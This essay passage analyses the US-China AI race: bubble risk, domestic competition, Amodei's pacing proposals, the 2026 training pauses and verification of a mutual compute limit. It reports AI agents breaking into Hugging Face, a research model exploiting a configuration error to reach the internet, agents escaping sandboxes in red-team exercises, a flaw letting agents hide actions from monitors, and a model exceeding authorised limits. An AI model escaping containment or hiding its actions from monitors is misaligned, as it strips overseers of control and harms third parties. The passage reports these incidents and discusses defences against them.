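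In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. The same month Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said the AI investment boom might end in a crash, as the dot-com boom did. He thought a wider financial crisis was less likely because companies had borrowed little to fund the investment.

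Debt matters because it can spread losses beyond a company's shareholders. If a company has paid for its data centres from profits and the demand never comes, its shareholders are poorer and may spend less. If it has borrowed the money and can't repay, its lenders lose too, and they may stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI. Gourinchas's reassurance therefore weakens as companies borrow more to build data centres.

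Competition encourages this spending. A company that suspects the industry is building too much may keep building anyway, because if it stops first, its customers will go to competitors that have the capacity. American companies are not spending this much to keep up with China, whose internet companies account for only a small fraction of spending worldwide. Washington adds to the pressure indirectly. Quick permits let companies commit more money before they know what demand will be, and investors may expect the government to rescue an industry it calls vital to national security.

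A financial crash would be a different kind of harm from an escaped AI system, because economies recover from crashes. It would matter for the race mostly because, as CSIS warned, it could shrink the American building programme.

### American competitors and Chinese ones

Much of this evidence supports the view that American companies are mainly racing each other. OpenAI declared a "code red" in late 2025 because Google's Gemini 3 had beaten its models on major benchmarks and was gaining users. Built In claims that OpenAI then rushed out GPT-5.2 despite known problems, though this is a commentator's reading of internal memos. A Google model that is ahead threatens OpenAI's near-term revenue more than a Chinese model that is half a year behind.

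This reply weakens the claim that rivalry with China has made AI more dangerous, but innovation-first policy may still have added to the danger. A company that slows down voluntarily loses its position if its competitors don't slow down too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made this point after OpenAI paused some of its work, saying that the race gives everyone an incentive "to work at breakneck speed" (quoted from The Verge in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*).

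A federal rule could remove much of that problem by binding all the American companies at once. Advocates of innovation-first policy oppose such rules, largely because of China. Chinese competition may therefore have raised the risk more because Washington responded by leaving the companies to compete without common rules than because the companies feared Chinese rivals. Anthropic's complaint about the political climate fits this explanation, although it comes from a company that wants more regulation.

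Another reply is that leading companies do much of the safety research, so the world is safer if they stay ahead. They do have better access to the models that need studying. Anthropic built filters against biological weapons, OpenAI developed the monitoring that would have caught the July attack, and METR could examine the most advanced models only because four companies gave it access. But OpenAI had not switched its monitoring on when the attack happened. Also, a company needs to be near the frontier to do safety research, but it does not need to be first. A company that lost two months to better precautions would still have very capable models to study.

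Falling behind also has risks. If CAISI's results are typical, a world where most people used Chinese models would have weaker protection against misuse, at least until Chinese developers improved their safeguards. Protection would also weaken if an American company took precautions alone and lost its customers to a less careful one. Because the danger comes from weaker safeguards, this argument supports staying competitive with safeguards in place, but it doesn't justify abandoning them to stay ahead.

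### Evidence that would settle the cause

Internal records would help most in determining whether racing played a part. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. Emails might show who decided to run the tests without monitoring, and whether they were worried about a release date, Google or DeepSeek. They might also show that nobody made a decision, which would be better evidence for Khlaaf's explanation than for haste.

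Companies could also publish how long they test each model. If Chinese competition shortens testing, test times should fall after strong Chinese releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 or Kimi K3 in July 2026. If American competition matters more, test times should fall after new models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Better testing tools would shorten tests gradually, regardless of when competitors released models.

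A laboratory could test whether the failures of 2026 came from the models' greater capability or from developers' carelessness. It would give older and newer models the same impossible tasks under the same safeguards, in an environment with no connection to real systems. If newer models break out far more often, developers need stronger safeguards even when they aren't in a hurry. If good safeguards hold for all the models, the failures happened mostly because developers chose not to use such safeguards.

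The White House accord may provide another test, since it brings in outside auditors. If competition among American companies is the main cause of serious failures, shared standards should reduce them even while Chinese developers keep up the pressure. Reported incidents could rise at first, because auditors will find some that companies would have missed or kept quiet. A fair comparison would need to count incidents per test, grade them by severity, and include the same figures from Chinese laboratories to show whether American haste is unusual.

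## Whether a lead can be spent on caution

Some people who fear an AI race still want the United States to stay ahead in it. They would limit China's supply of advanced chips and use the resulting lead to give American developers time to slow down once their systems become dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for this position at greatest length, and his version has changed considerably since early 2025.

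### From chip controls to pacing

After DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls had become even more "existentially important", because they would keep democracies ahead. Many other people had concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes Amodei's fear that without the controls China would take "a commanding lead on the global stage". That December, his colleague Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor in the gap.

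In January 2026 Amodei linked the controls to timing. He said that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI probably fell within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By then he was also arguing that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises it.

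In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The signers were asking for less than a pause, because a government can build that capacity without yet deciding to slow anyone down.

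Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Companies would keep training models under his plan, but they would take longer to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan has three steps:

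1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

An Anthropic co-founder believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would combine a slowdown with limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation.

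In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. The law would include risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, as well as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### How much delay a lead can buy

If the United States is six and a half months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their pace, it cannot take an extra year without losing its lead. If American developers stop, China catches up in six and a half months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 13 months, by which time the Americans are six and a half months behind where they would have been at full speed. Either way, American developers can delay by six and a half months before they lose the lead. A one-year delay would put China five and a half months ahead, and a two-year delay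 would put it 17 and a half months ahead.

Amodei's plan therefore needs a longer lead, an agreement with China, or some reason for Chinese progress to slow when American progress does. ChinaTalk offers such a reason by describing Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist rides close behind another to save effort. Besides distilling models and copying methods, they can buy training data a few months late at a much lower price. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from.

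ChinaTalk bases its figures on an IFP estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. (The sevenfold gap given earlier compares whole countries.) On those figures, the 16-fold advantage should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about six and a half months.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on compute would shorten the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about three and a quarter months. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to just under ten. Chinese developers now recover half of the lead through distillation, or six and a half months. If they still recovered six and a half months, the remaining lead would be about three months. If they still recovered half,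 it would be about five. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would take a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

Holding back finished models would give up less of the lead than slowing their development. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for six more months, Chinese developers would also wait six more months to learn from it, and the real gap between the laboratories might not change much. The delay would give hospitals and power companies more time to prepare, but it would not help researchers trying to keep control of the newest systems, because capabilities inside the laboratories would keep growing at the same rate.

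Drafting, or learning from American models, protects the US lead less than ChinaTalk's argument suggests. Chinese developers can keep learning from the American models already on sale, so an American slowdown today would barely affect how soon they reach the current American level. The lack of newer American models to learn from would slow them mainly after that. Drafting is therefore a stronger reason to expect China to struggle to overtake the US than to expect it to catch up slowly.

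American companies are also trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports early evidence that Anthropic has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. If these defences hold, the United States will have a longer lead to use for caution, but a slowdown at home will do less to slow China. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

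### Why a lead is hard to spend

Critics object that a country which has worked hard to get ahead will find reasons to stay ahead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By that reasoning, the lead becomes more valuable as AI becomes more dangerous, so there is never a good time to give up some of it for caution.

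The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that people in Washington worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, but that this worry narrowed to China. The resulting policy, it says, was to promote American companies and hold Chinese ones back, starting with the chip controls of October 2022.

No single company controls the national lead, either. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses ground to OpenAI, and the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before. The two-team race model, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution, treats the leader as a single player with no rivals at home. Amodei admits that although a company at the front can do more to raise the industry's standards, its being there also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for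 the sake of its mission.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself, and notes that the company proposing to slow the race is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's motives don't make the proposal wrong, but they strengthen the case for a law that sets in advance what would trigger a slowdown and how long it would last, because a company deciding in the middle of a race can always find another reason to delay slowing down.

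In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but makes the more basic objection that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Any answer has to account for the danger, described by Katzke and Futerman, that a rival attacks before the lead becomes decisive. The Chinese government could see a lead long enough to allow two years of caution as one meant to be permanent.

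### The pauses of 2026

American developers slowed down several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. OpenAI made the halt public on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. A longer list of work stayed paused until staff could move it to more secure systems.

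The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not disclose this until 23 October.

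OpenAI used those 11 days to let teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and staff then repaired the weaknesses those agents had used. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even a short halt can apparently produce useful safety work. But METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

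Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

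Two weeks is about 6% of a lead of seven or eight months, and 11 days is about 5%. If China had come a day closer for every day lost, the lead would have shrunk by roughly a ninth. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because only some of OpenAI's work stopped and its American competitors kept training. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the effect on the gap. Estimates of the gap itself from November and December show no clear drop, but they are too imprecise to detect a loss of 25 days.

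Shelving a release affects the publicly visible lead more than the actual one, since a company can keep using and studying a model it doesn't sell.

Permanent safeguards may delay a company longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers (running models, as opposed to training them). If monitoring added 20% to the compute for everything the company did, the earlier formula for compliance costs gives a delay of about two months when the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, and about five weeks when it falls sixfold. The true delay must be shorter, because the monitoring covers only part of the company's work. It would also be a one-time delay that doesn't grow with each new model.

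The pauses weaken the objection that companies never give up any of their lead. Yet OpenAI paused only after its own agents had got out of control, and it resumed within days or weeks. A company willing to pause for 11 days after such an incident might still refuse to pause for six months because of a forecast.

### Whether China would slow down

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leavy (2026) agrees with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This view assumes that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed.

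China's rules give some support to that assumption, because they cover public services and leave research largely alone. ChinaTalk also sees evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush out their models. But the delays in releasing Baidu's chatbot and the parameters of GLM-5.3 show some willingness to hold back a release, though they give little evidence about training.

Chinese leaders talk about safety more readily than Trump does. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping said their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China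 Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

Alberto writes that Beijing still dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance.

This complaint has some merit. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. If both countries then stopped at their present levels, China would have agreed to stay half a year behind, and the controls would make it harder for China to catch up once the limit ended. In the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, the follower receives other discoveries in return for its restraint, whereas export controls take something away from it. Chinese leaders might still accept such a limit if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared coming second.

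Nobody can yet say how China would respond to an American slowdown, because Washington has neither slowed down nor offered to. Xi risks nothing by making his statements while Trump is refusing limits on both countries' behalf.

### What the two presidents have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", wording diplomats usually use for talks that included disagreement. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and that Xi had accepted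 Trump's preferred name for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

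Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway and lasted about an hour. Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement.

The warning channel could be useful soon. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government had attacked them. A call from Washington might prevent a dangerous mistake. But Washington would first have to know about the breach, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the one at Hugging Face.

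The military agreement is harder to rely on because nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person approved a strike or merely watched it happen, and the word "major" is open to interpretation. Neither measure limits how fast either country develops AI. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

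### What a mutual limit would have to verify

IFP recommends that the American government use the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the verification technology together. Releases are the easiest to verify because they are public, so an agreement to test models before release could start with little intrusion. But it would miss models that a company uses only for its own research, and those models matter most if the fear is recursive self-improvement.

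To enforce a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to find any run above an agreed size. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a figure used in American law, a run of that size would take about 32,000 H100 chips three months at 40% of their rated speed. The chips would draw tens of megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site that large, but they can't show what its computers are doing.

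Smaller runs are much easier to hide. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as high as GPT-5, yet Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute implies that fewer than 2,000 H100s could have trained it in three months. That many chips would fit in an ordinary data centre. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would require inspectors to monitor a huge number of sites, and it would have to keep falling as training became more efficient.

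Inspectors could also count chips and check where they are. One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted computer to send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within five milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so the test can prove that a chip is close to the trusted computer but not that it is far away. The test works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another machine.

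An inventory would also have to include smuggled chips, whose owners don't want to admit having them. China would have to order Huawei to build a similar location check into its chips.

The same data-centre chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run AI agents that do research. Traditional training needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips or measure the traffic. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused twice, is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

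In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer would describe the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. This could confirm a run that the developer had declared, but inspectors would still need a complete list of chips to find a hidden run. They would also need a way to check declared runs without learning the developer's methods or copying the model.

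Resident evaluators, such as those Anthropic has invited, can see much more, including what research agents are doing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories on those terms, and China has little reason to trust evaluators an American company has chosen.

The American lead of six and a half months makes imperfect verification easier for Washington to accept. If inspectors took three months to notice that Chinese developers were breaking a limit, the United States would still have about half of that lead. If American developers broke the limit for three months, China would fall nine and a half months behind. Chinese leaders would therefore want stronger proof of compliance, which inspectors could provide only by looking closely at the American laboratories with the most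 secrets to lose.
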